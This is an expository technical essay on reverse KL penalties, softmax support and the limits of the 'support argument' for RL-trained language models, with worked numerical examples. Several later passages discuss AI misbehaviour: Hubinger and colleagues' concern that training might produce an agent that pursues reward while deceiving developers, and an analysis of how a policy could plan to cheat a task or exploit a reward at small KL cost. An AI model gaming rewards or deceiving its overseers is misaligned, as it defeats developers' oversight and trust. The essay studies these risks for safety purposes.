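# Reverse KL, rare modes and the limits of the support argument for softmax language models

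## Language models as distributions over text, and training with a KL penalty

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Developers first fit it to a large body of writing and then usually train it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model generates answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network that predicts human preferences, while in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and they usually measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL)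 divergence.

According to the support argument, the mathematics of the KL penalty implies that penalised reinforcement learning can only shift probability among outputs the starting model could already produce. On this view, one should not expect such training to take a model far from what it already does. How much follows from the argument depends on what "could already produce" means for a model that assigns probabilities to outputs.

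### From logits to the probability of a whole output

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "yes", "no" and a marker that ends the output, and that their logits at the first step are 4, 2 and −1. The exponentials of these logits are 54.6, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 62.4. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives "yes" a probability of 0.876, "no" 0.118 and the end marker 0.006. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logit for "yes" is two higher than the logit for "no", so "yes" is e², or about 7.4, times as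 probable.

The model then draws a token, appends it to the text and computes new logits for the next position. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If "no" has probability 0.118 at the first step, a second "no" has probability 0.30 after it, and the end marker then has probability 0.90, the output "no no" has probability 0.118 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.032. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product over thousands of tokens is too small for a computer to store. In this example, the natural logarithms add up to about −3.4.

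This product rule lets us ignore individual tokens for most purposes and treat a model as a single probability distribution over complete outputs, given a prompt. The base model, π0, is that distribution before reinforcement learning, and the policy, π, is the distribution that training changes.

### Support

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the formal definition. For example, if a model has five possible outputs and gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.1499, D 0.0001 and E exactly 0, its support is A, B, C and D.

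D is in the support just as A is, although it appears on average only once in 10,000 samples. Support depends only on whether an output's probability is above zero, not on how large it is. A second model could give D a probability of 0.97 and have the same support, yet behave very differently. Support is also hard to determine by sampling. A thousand draws from the first model will most likely contain neither D nor E, so an observer could not tell from them that D is rare and E is impossible. If the model gave E a probability of one in a trillion, it would have full support, meaning that every permitted output has a probability above zero.

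A language model's probability for an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The output is therefore in the support exactly when none of those probabilities is zero.

### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence compares two distributions, P and Q, over the same outputs:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) × log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y. It equals the average, for outputs drawn from P, of the log probability under P minus the log probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

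Let there be two outputs, A and B. Q gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and P gives each of them 0.5. Then:

KL(P||Q) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614

KL(Q||P) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

With natural logarithms, divergence is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e in probability. A divergence of 1.614 nats means that samples from P are, on geometric average, about five times as probable under P as under Q, because e^1.614 is about 5.

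The two results differ because the averages run over different samples. Under P, output B comes up half the time and contributes log 50 each time. It comes up in only 1% of samples under Q, so it hardly affects that average. Because swapping P and Q changes the KL, it is not a true distance, though, as Lambert notes, practitioners often call it one.

The asymmetry becomes extreme when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models (generators used mostly for images), goes through this case term by term. If P gives B zero probability, B adds nothing to KL(P||Q), which is only 0.01 nats, while KL(Q||P) is infinite. If instead Q gives B zero probability and P still gives each outcome one half, KL(P||Q) is infinite and KL(Q||P) is 0.69 nats. So KL(P||Q) can be small when P rules out something Q can produce, but it is infinite whenever P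 can produce something Q cannot.

In the literature on training, the trained policy is the first argument of reverse KL and the second argument of forward KL. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers, minimises a forward KL. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty uses reverse KL.

### The objective

KL-penalised reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value of

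J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π||π0)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises average reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They stress that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. In practice, the collapse produces repetitive and less fluent text, which earlier researchers had observed in tasks from translation to code generation.

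The penalty favors policies that keep the base model's fluency and range. The coefficient β sets how much extra average reward is needed to offset each nat of KL divergence from the base model. In the two-output example, suppose Q is the base model, B has a reward of 1 and A has a reward of 0. The base model then scores 0.01, with no penalty. A policy that splits its probability evenly has an average reward of 0.50 and a penalty of β × 1.614. At β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.32, so the policy scores 0.18 and improves on the base model. At β = 1 its score falls to −1.11, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

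Whether the KL penalty helps depends on the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) theoretically analyzes tasks in which the model must choose a valid next node. In these tasks, the penalty preserves diversity but lowers training accuracy somewhat, and it can hinder learning when a weak base model gives valid steps a low probability.

To estimate the penalty, a training program samples outputs from the current policy, computes each output's log-probability under both models and subtracts. The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so the estimate is too, and a shift that averages 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Training does not always follow the objective exactly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of the KL can still give biased gradients, depending on where it appears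 in the algorithm, and that some of these configurations make training unstable.

The KL coefficient β is often small in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) treats β = 0.001 as a common value, at which the even split above would incur a penalty of less than 0.002 units of reward. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert cites an open-source training library with a fixed β of 0.05. He also reports that many recent recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. An argument that starts from the KL-penalised objective does not directly apply to those recipes, although Lambert adds that a model which learns from its own samples tends to stay near its starting point anyway.

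### Two roles of reverse KL

Reverse KL appears in two places in this training, and people often confuse them. The first is the penalty in the objective J, KL(π||π0), which measures how far the policy has moved from the base model. The second is KL(π||π*), where π* is the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model's probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. This second divergence isn't written into the objective, but the policy that maximises J also minimises KL(π||π*). Korbak and colleagues warn explicitly that the two divergences are different.

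*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that a policy's objective falls short of the best possible value by exactly β × KL(π||π*). In the two-output example with β = 0.2, multiplying B's probability of 0.01 by exp(1/0.2), about 148, and renormalising gives a π* with probability 0.60 on B.

| Policy | Probability of B | Objective J | KL to the base model (nats) | KL to π* (nats) |
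|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.177 | 1.61 | 0.02 |
| π* | 0.60 | 0.181 | 2.09 | 0 |

As training succeeds, the KL to the base model rises from 0 to 2.09 nats while the KL to π* falls from 0.86 to 0. Practitioners watch the first of these during a run. A small KL to π* means that the policy is close to the optimum of the training objective, and it can get there after moving far from the base model. In this example, B's share of outputs rises from 1% to 60%.

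Discussions of "reverse KL" often confuse its role as a penalty with its role in describing how training approaches π*. The claim that training keeps a model close to the base model is about the penalty. The claim that training is mode-seeking, or inclined to concentrate on one cluster of outputs, is usually about the approach to π*. The direction of the penalty does not always carry over to the approach. GX-Chen and colleagues show that training with a reverse-KL penalty minimises the reverse KL to π*, but that training with a forward-KL penalty does not minimise a forward KL to any fixed target. They also show that the optimum under a forward-KL penalty can give probability to outputs that have none under the base model, if the reward is highest there. The support argument depends on the fact that this cannot happen under a reverse-KL penalty.

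Any output with probability zero under π0 is guaranteed to have probability zero under π*, so the ideal result of training stays, as Lambert puts it, inside the base model's support. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in RLVR, infers from the same multiplicative form that reverse-KL training gains stability but limits exploration as a result. The objection is that the support guarantee excludes almost nothing. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) state in *The Invisible Leash*, an unmasked softmax with finite logits gives every permitted output a probability above zero.

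## Why the reward-tilted model keeps the base model's support

The support guarantee follows from the form of the best possible policy, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find that form. Take one prompt, and let the policy be any probability distribution over outputs, whether or not a neural network could represent it. With r(y) for the reward of output y, the training objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

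Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), both sums fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

This is nearly a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the values π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to one, so they are not a probability distribution. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z × π*(y) into the objective and moving log Z out of the sum gives

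J(π) = β( log Z − KL(π||π*) )

Z depends on the base model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy, so training can change only KL(π||π*). That divergence is zero only at π = π*, so the objective has a single maximum there, equal to β log Z.

We can apply the formula to the previous section's model, which has five possible outputs. Suppose β is 0.1, D and E each have a reward of 1, and the other three outputs have a reward of 0.

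| Output | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.187 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.078 |
| C | 0.1499 | 0 | 1 | 0.1499 | 0.047 |
| D | 0.0001 | 1 | 22,026 | 2.20 | 0.688 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 22,026 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to a Z of 3.20, and the best attainable score is 0.1 × ln 3.20, or 0.116. D rises from one sample in 10,000 to about two in three. E has the same reward and the same multiplier of 22,026, but its probability stays at zero because the base model gives it zero probability. A, B and C shrink by the same factor, so their relative proportions don't change.

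The derivation requires Z to be finite, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* states explicitly. Z is always finite if the reward has an upper limit, but may not be otherwise. Suppose a base model ends its output with probability one half after each token, and the reward is one point per token. At β = 1, each extra token halves the base probability but multiplies the tilt by about 2.7, so Z is infinite. Then no best policy exists, because a longer output always scores higher.

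The reward-tilted model can match any target distribution p that has the same support as the base model π0, because the reward β log( p(y)/π0(y) ) makes the tilted distribution exactly p. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses a reward of this type, which is positive where the base model gives an output too little probability and negative where it gives too much, and recovers its target exactly. In practice, the rewards that developers use narrow the range of distributions the model can reach. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as it was under the base model. This limit is about 22,026 at β = 0.1 and e^1000, a 435-digit number, at β = 0.001.

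### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence (the posterior) by multiplying its probability beforehand (the prior) by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood), then renormalising. The formula for π* has the same structure. Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior.

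A likelihood of this kind cannot exceed one, so they assume that rewards run from minus infinity up to zero. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this assumption, because subtracting the same constant from every reward changes Z but not π*. In the example, subtracting 1 gives A, B and C a likelihood of e^−10, about 0.000045, and D a likelihood of 1. Bayes' rule then gives D a posterior of 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000045), which is again about 0.69. The "evidence" is an artificial yes-or-no variable for whether an output counts as optimal. It has a more natural meaning in one of their examples, where the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

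On this reading, β sets the strength of the evidence, and a smaller β means that a given difference in reward moves the posterior further. A hypothesis with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability whatever the evidence, which is the support guarantee in Bayesian terms.

Training becomes a case of variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a posterior that can't be computed directly. It adjusts a distribution that is easy to sample from to make its KL divergence to the posterior as small as possible. Korbak and colleagues argue that this explains why the KL penalty belongs in the objective, where it otherwise looks like a patch to stop the model from collapsing onto a single output. Under this interpretation, training can fail because developers choose the wrong posterior as the target or because they approximate the right one badly.

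Rejection sampling can also draw from the posterior π* without any training. It samples outputs from the base model and keeps each one with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward. The kept outputs follow π* exactly, but in the example the procedure keeps only about one draw in 6,900.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) develops a less wasteful version for agents, language models that act in an environment over many steps. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel. A small, separately trained network estimates how much more reward each run will collect, and at chosen steps the program drops the weak runs and duplicates the promising ones. With exact estimates, the surviving runs would approach samples from π* as their number grew. The network in the experiments only approximates the quantity the theory requires, but the method still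 outperformed prompting on simulated online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. With enough parallel runs, it also outperformed GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model's weights. Since every action came from an unmodified model, the gain came entirely from selecting among things the model already did.

### Three claims about support

The statement that reinforcement learning stays inside the base model's support can mean at least three things, and they rest on different assumptions.

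If every reward is finite and β is above zero, π* has the same support as π0. The factor exp(r/β) is then positive and finite, so multiplying by it keeps zero probabilities at zero and positive probabilities above zero. This result describes the optimum of an idealised problem with a finite Z and a fixed reference model. Korbak and colleagues point out that π* may lie outside the set of distributions the network can represent, in which case training can only approximate it. The result also doesn't cover the policy developers get when they stop a run early, because that policy is not π*.

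A reward of minus infinity removes an output from the support of π*, because exp(−∞) is zero. The support of π* can therefore be smaller than the base model's, but not larger. Korbak and colleagues discuss a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Its target is the base model with every cursing text removed and the rest rescaled, which is the π* for a reward of minus infinity on texts that curse and zero on all others. If every output in the base model's support had a reward of minus infinity, Z would be zero and π* would not exist.

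A different argument covers policies that are far from the optimum. Any policy with a finite KL(π||π0) has its support inside the base model's, because the KL is infinite if the policy gives even one millionth of its probability to an output the base model cannot produce, such as E. This assumes nothing about rewards, so it holds even when some rewards are minus infinity, and it applies to any policy, including one written by hand. However, a policy with finite KL can still drop outputs that the base model produces. A policy that always produces A drops B, C and D entirely, and its KL is only 0.51 nats.

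The KL penalty makes the finite-KL claim relevant to training. If β is above zero and rewards have an upper limit, a policy with infinite KL scores minus infinity, which is worse than the unchanged base model. But finiteness is a weak requirement, since even a KL of ten thousand nats meets it. The penalty is also averaged only over the prompts used in training. The objective has no KL term for other prompts, so neither the optimum claim nor the finite-KL claim follows from it for those prompts.

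The remaining claim is that training never directly reinforces an output that the policy cannot produce. Policy-gradient methods, the usual algorithms, learn from outputs that the current policy has generated, so an output it cannot produce never receives a score. This holds whether or not training uses a KL penalty or reaches an optimum, but only if all the training data comes from the policy itself. If developers mix in human demonstrations or another model's solutions, the network can learn from outputs that it would not have produced.

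Sampling limits only which outputs training can reinforce directly. All outputs share the same parameters, so an update that makes one proof more probable also changes the probability of proofs the model has never written. The limit also depends on the current policy, which changes during training. After a thousand updates, the model may often produce something it would hardly ever have produced at the start, and training can then reinforce it. A softmax model gives every permitted output a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit comes from the limited number of samples in a run. A program cannot average a reward of minus infinity into an update, so developers have to substitute a large finite penalty, which leaves the unwanted outputs in the support of π*.

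### What changes when β is zero

Adjusting β during training changes π* but not its support, which is the same for every positive β. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that raised β when the KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per step.

When β is exactly zero, r/β and π* are undefined, and the objective is just the average reward. In the five-output example, a policy that always produces E scores 1, the same as a policy that always produces D. The optimum claim therefore no longer holds. The finite-KL claim is still mathematically true, but the objective no longer keeps the KL finite, so the claim doesn't constrain the outcome of training, and only the sampling claim is left.

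Setting β to zero can give a different result from letting β shrink towards zero. As β shrinks, π* approaches the base model restricted to its highest-scoring outputs. Suppose that A and B are both correct answers with a reward of 1 and that all other outputs have a reward of 0. In the limit, A gets 71% and B gets 29%, which preserves their original ratio of 0.60 to 0.25. When β is zero, the base model is no longer part of the objective and influences the result only as the starting point of training. Every division of probability between A and B then has the same average reward, so the split depends on how training proceeds. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses training with very small steps in a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In that setting, without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability,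 which in this example would mean A alone.

Several published recipes use β = 0. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length before they answer, omits the KL term on the grounds that such models can move far from their starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Lambert helped develop TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. He reports that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and that the final version had no KL penalty.

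Lambert also describes how recipes for agents are replacing the penalty with methods that limit the gap between the model that generated the samples and the model being updated, which can drift apart during long runs. This keeps the updates stable but does not constrain the policy to stay near the base model. Some runs still stay fairly close to it. Lambert shows a run of about a million episodes on a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0, in which the measured KL to the reference rose at first and then fluctuated without climbing steadily.

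Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model during training. The training runs in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, to let the policy explore further over thousands of steps while keeping training stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar reset for prolonged training. If each stage reaches its optimum before the reset, the second stage multiplies the already tilted distribution by exp(r/β) again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that the optimum after i stages equals the optimum of a single stage with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i. With β = 0.1, two stages would raise D in the table from 0.0001 to 0.688 and then to 0.99998.

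The support stays the same after any number of these resets, since each stage multiplies zero by a finite number. However, once the reference has been through several rounds of training, a KL of a few nats from it is a poor measure of the distance from the original base model. The equivalence also applies only to the optima. In the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simply lowering β did not match the benefits of resets, which the paper attributes to the resets' effect on the course of training.

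### From reweighting to conditioning

If π* is the base model updated on evidence, fine-tuning seems to select among behaviours the model already has rather than create new ones. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) base a safety proposal partly on this idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They treat a pre-trained language model as a predictor of the text the world would contain, and look for ways to get useful work from it by conditioning, which means supplying an observation and letting the model predict what would go with it. Prompting is the simplest way to condition, but fine-tuning with a KL penalty can express conditions that are hard to put in a prompt, such as requiring the text to meet certain criteria.

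Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the claim that real training works like this, which they call "plausible, but uncertain". If it is true, a fine-tuned model is well described as the original predictor under some condition. They worry that training could instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly while deceiving its developers. Developers could try to choose a safe condition for a predictor, but changing the condition gives no assurance about an agent with its own objective.

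Their doubts are about what happens inside the network. To predict text by people who plan, a model needs some machinery for planning, and reinforcement learning could repurpose that machinery to pursue reward directly and discard the rest of the predictor. Or the intended condition could be so complicated that training would more easily find a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward. They suggest that a KL penalty might help preserve the predictor, because the policy would have to stay good at general prediction.

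Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not determine which condition training has imposed. A reward of 1 for a picture with a cat in it and 0 otherwise corresponds to a clear condition. A reward for helpfulness fits "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well. Hubinger and colleagues therefore favour rewards that are logarithms of estimated probabilities, which have a direct meaning in the Bayesian reading, or at least bounded rewards, which limit the size of the update.

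They also note that fine-tuned models often settle on one successful way of answering and neglect others that are equally good. The exact posterior would not do this, so it is evidence that real training departs from the theory. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, distinguishes two claims. The first is that RLHF implements conditioning in the limit, which follows from the derivation above. The second, stronger claim is that the models produced by actual training runs are best seen as conditional models.

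The derivation supports the optimistic inference less than the word "conditioning" suggests. With a suitable reward, every distribution on the base model's support is a posterior, including one that puts nearly all its probability on an output the base model almost never produced. In the table, D goes from one in 10,000 answers to most of them. The reward-tilted model can therefore differ greatly from the base model, even though it is accurate to call the change an update on evidence. The equation also covers only output probabilities, so it doesn't determine how the network computes its outputs, which is what the worry about agents concerns.

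A more modest hope is that the base model is a useful anchor even if training moves away from it. Korbak defends this idea against the view that a model of human text has absorbed human biases and would be better left behind if we had the right reward function. He answers that nobody can be certain of having the right one, and that a capable system may find an unexpected way to maximise it. Human text carries a lot of implicit information about what people want, so staying close to it might encourage a model to act in ways people can follow and keep it away from actions that no person would consider. Unlike the support guarantee, which holds however weak the penalty is, this argument needs a penalty strong enough to keep the model close to the base model.

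### Closeness to a known-good base model

A 2025 question on the AI Alignment Forum, *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, expresses a similar hope. It starts from the worry that powerful optimisers find solutions that score well but that nobody wanted. It quotes a thought experiment in which a man tries to get his mother out of a burning building by using a device that makes chosen outcomes more probable, and an explosion throws her body clear. The person asking thinks that such failures were common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and are much less common in language models, and looks for an explanation in the training algorithms.

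The explanation comes from a survey of methods from 1992 to 2024. Over that period, researchers increasingly compared each action with a baseline, shifted probability from worse actions to better ones and limited how much the policy could change in a single update. According to this argument, a system trained this way will generally not blow up a building to empty it quickly unless it has already succeeded with similar strategies. The person asking notes that the methods limit changes in the distribution over actions, while people care about the distribution over outcomes, and that they reduce the tendency to fail without eliminating it. The post ends by asking whether the trend will last and what the early signs of its end would be.

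Much of this argument depends on the sampling claim. A model has to try a strategy before training can reward it, and a model that starts from human text will mostly try ordinary strategies. This is a reason to expect fewer surprises early in training, even without a KL penalty. The limits on single updates give weaker support because they measure distance from the policy just before the update, so many small steps can add up to a large change. Only a penalty against a fixed reference measures the total distance from a known-good model. Recipes with β = 0 have no such penalty, and after a reset the reference is a model that reinforcement learning has already shaped. The argument also assumes that the base model is good in the relevant sense, but internet text contains many examples of deceit and sabotage.

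One reply to the question is that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences. It prevents gibberish, and a large enough β forces the model to write natural English, but it does little to restrain long-term plans. The model can still write long, polished paragraphs that lead up to blatantly exploiting the reward. This is an intuition, offered without an experiment, but it is consistent with how the penalty is calculated. The KL of an output is a sum over its tokens, and very few tokens can determine a plan. Suppose the base model starts a plan to cheat on a task in one attempt out of a hundred, and the policy starts one every time. That difference adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL. If the policy then carries out the plan as the base model would have, the paragraphs that follow add nothing to the penalty.

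## Why almost every output lies inside a softmax model's support

Exponentials are always positive, so a softmax over finite logits cannot give any token probability zero. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) describes this geometrically as the softmax reaching only the interior of the set of probability distributions, not the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. The probabilities can still be extremely small, and how small depends on the vocabulary size and the spread of the logits.

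### A floor under every probability

Let the vocabulary have V tokens, and let D be the gap between the highest and lowest logits at some position. A token with logit z has probability

p = exp(z) / Σ exp(z_j)

The numerator is at least exp(z_min). The sum has V terms, none larger than exp(z_max), so it is at most V × exp(z_max). Therefore

p ≥ exp(z_min) / (V × exp(z_max)) = exp(−D) / V

In the three-token example with logits 4, 2 and −1, D is 5 and the floor is 0.0022. The least likely token, the end marker, has a probability of 0.006. For a large model with V = 128,000 and D = 30, the logarithm of the floor is −30 − ln 128,000, or about −42 nats, which is a probability of roughly one in 10^18. Log probabilities add up over an output, so the floor for a particular string of 1,000 tokens is about −42,000 nats, a probability with about 18,000 zeros after the decimal point.

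A token approaches this worst case only if nearly all the others tie for the highest logit. If one token has most of the probability instead, the softmax denominator is close to exp(z_max), and the least likely token has a log-probability of about −30 nats.

The same floor can apply in every context. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, computes each logit by taking the dot product of a fixed vector for the token and a hidden state, which is a vector computed from the text so far. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that the hidden states of a transformer with a fixed number of layers stay within a bounded region, however long the text grows. The logits are therefore bounded too, and a single value of D is large enough for all contexts.

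*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) applies this bound to the end marker. The marker's probability stays above some fixed positive number at every step, so the model eventually stops with probability one. Other architectures can lack this property. If the end marter had probability 1/(e^t + 1) at step t, every finite text would still have a positive probability, but texts that never end would have about 60% of the total. Transformers lose no probability this way, so they can be treated as distributions over complete outputs.

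### Possible strings and likely behaviours

Many vocabularies include every byte, so their tokens can spell out any text. The support of a model with such a vocabulary contains every working program and every correct proof that fits within the length limit, along with every broken program, every false proof and far more gibberish. A network with random weights has the same support as a trained one with the same vocabulary, so knowing that an output is in a model's support doesn't help us judge whether the model has any ability to produce it.

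The probability of a single string is also a poor measure of how rare a behaviour is. If a model writes ordinary prose at an average of one nat per token, a typical 1,000-token answer has a probability of about e^−1000, even though similar answers appear all the time. Each one is improbable because the probability is spread over so many of them. A behaviour, such as answering in French or cheating on a test, is a set of strings, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. That sum can be close to one even if no string in the set has a probability above e^−1000.

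The floor of −42,000 nats applies to a string in which every token is the least likely one available. A coherent text with a few surprising choices has a much higher log-probability. If 995 tokens have a log-probability of −1 nat each and five have −10 each, the total is −1,045 nats, only 45 below the typical answer.

### Why training leaves no zeros

During pre-training, a model reads a long text and receives a cross-entropy loss at each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that this loss approaches infinity as the probability approaches zero. Giving zero probability to a single token that occurs would therefore make the total loss infinite, however well the model predicted the rest. Developers often go through the training text only once, so each update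 uses text the model has not seen, and keeping some probability on unexpected words lowers the loss. Hewitt and colleagues therefore make the idealised assumption that a language model is a mixture of the true distribution of language, which has zeros, and a nearly uniform distribution, which has none.

The argument from infinite loss covers only tokens that occur in the data. If a token never follows a given context in the data, the softmax still keeps its probability there above zero, although a probability of zero would not increase the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to an unobserved token's logit equals the token's probability, so the downward push on the logit weakens as the token becomes less likely. A probability of zero would require a logit of minus infinity, which no finite number of updates can reach.

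Older language models could assign a word zero probability. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows the preceding few words. Most of these counts are zero, so developers add a small probability for unseen combinations by hand. When Hewitt and colleagues sampled from a five-word model smoothed this way, the text turned into nonsense once an unseen combination came up, because the model had no useful counts for what should follow. Without smoothing, such a model could never produce a five-word sequence absent from its training text, so if it were the base model, the support guarantee would rule out most of what people write.

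Reinforcement learning does not create zeros in a softmax policy either, since each update changes the logits by a finite amount. This holds even when a checker gives correct outputs a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. With that reward, π* approaches the base model restricted to correct outputs as β shrinks, a limit that Dymetman (2026) calls the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. In his example, the base model is correct half the time, and wrong outputs keep a total probability under π* of about 0.00005 at β = 0.1 and about e^−100 at β = 0.01. Because wrong outputs have nonzero probability at every positive β, the KL from π* to the filtered model is infinite. It is also infinite for any other policy with full support, which, as Dymetman notes, includes every standard model that generates text token by token.

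### The vacuity argument

The objection to the support argument can now be stated in three steps:

1. The support guarantee excludes an output only if the base model gives it probability zero.
2. A base model with finite logits and an unmasked softmax gives every permitted output a probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues remark.
3. The guarantee therefore excludes no permitted output of such a model.

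The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the support argument has to show either that real systems violate the second premise or that something other than the support limits training.

The theorem no longer holds if we count very small probabilities as zero, though this is a natural way to defend the support argument. Multiplying by exp(r/β) keeps an exact zero at zero, but it can raise a small positive probability above any threshold. Suppose we count any probability below one in a million as zero, and the base model gives an output a probability of one in ten million. If that output has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, then its probability under π* is about 0.002, well above the threshold.

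This conclusion does not imply that training will find any particular output, or that the KL penalty has no effect. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, an output's log-probability can rise by at most 1,000 nats, so a string that starts at −42,000 nats remains extremely improbable. It remains so because of the size of β and its low starting probability, not because it lies outside the support.

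### Where real systems do have zeros

The second premise describes a model that samples from its full softmax. Real systems often change the probabilities before sampling or restrict the output in other ways, and a few models don't use a softmax for their output.

| Source of zeros | What it makes impossible | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k and top-p sampling | Strings with a token below the cut; a behaviour only if every route to it needs such a token | Mostly deployment; sometimes training samples; rarely the KL |
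| Masks and grammars | Strings outside the permitted format; a behaviour if it needs a forbidden action | Deployment, and training or the KL if developers apply the mask there |
| Length limits | Longer strings; a behaviour only if no version of it fits | Training samples and deployment |
| Underflow | Extremely improbable tokens, and the strings that contain them | Mainly sampling code, in training or deployment |
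| Sparse alternatives to softmax | Strings that contain a zero-probability token; a behaviour only if this blocks every route | Training, the KL and deployment |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. In the three-token example, "yes" and "no" together hold more than 0.99 of the probability, so a cut at p = 0.95 sets the end marker's probability to zero. This removes a whole behaviour, because there is only one way to give an empty answer and the cut makes it impossible.

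Most behaviours can begin in more than one way, and whether a behaviour remains possible under top-p sampling depends on how its improbability is spread across its tokens. Top-p sampling always keeps a token with a probability above 1 − p. At p = 0.95, it therefore keeps a behaviour that starts with four tokens of probability 0.3 each, although the four together have a probability of only 0.008. But if a behaviour depends on a token of probability 0.01 and another token in that position has a probability of 0.97, the behaviour is excluded. Top-p sampling can also exclude sensible text. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document opens with "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes every other next token.

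Developers accept this because the full softmax too often produces implausible words. *Sparse Text Generation* (Martins, Marinho and Martins, 2020) notes that both methods apply only when the model generates text, and training still uses the original softmax. This arrangement is still common in deployment. For example, NVIDIA's page on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, *deepseek v3 2*, recommends a top-p of 0.95.

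The support argument still fails when applied to the base model as deployed, with its truncated probabilities, if the KL penalty refers to the full softmax, as it normally does. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.96 and a rival 0.03. A cut at 0.95 removes the rival. If outputs that begin with the rival get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, then at β = 0.2 the rival has a probability of 0.82 under π*, and the same cut now keeps it. Training has added outputs to the deployed system's support without changing the support of the underlying softmax.

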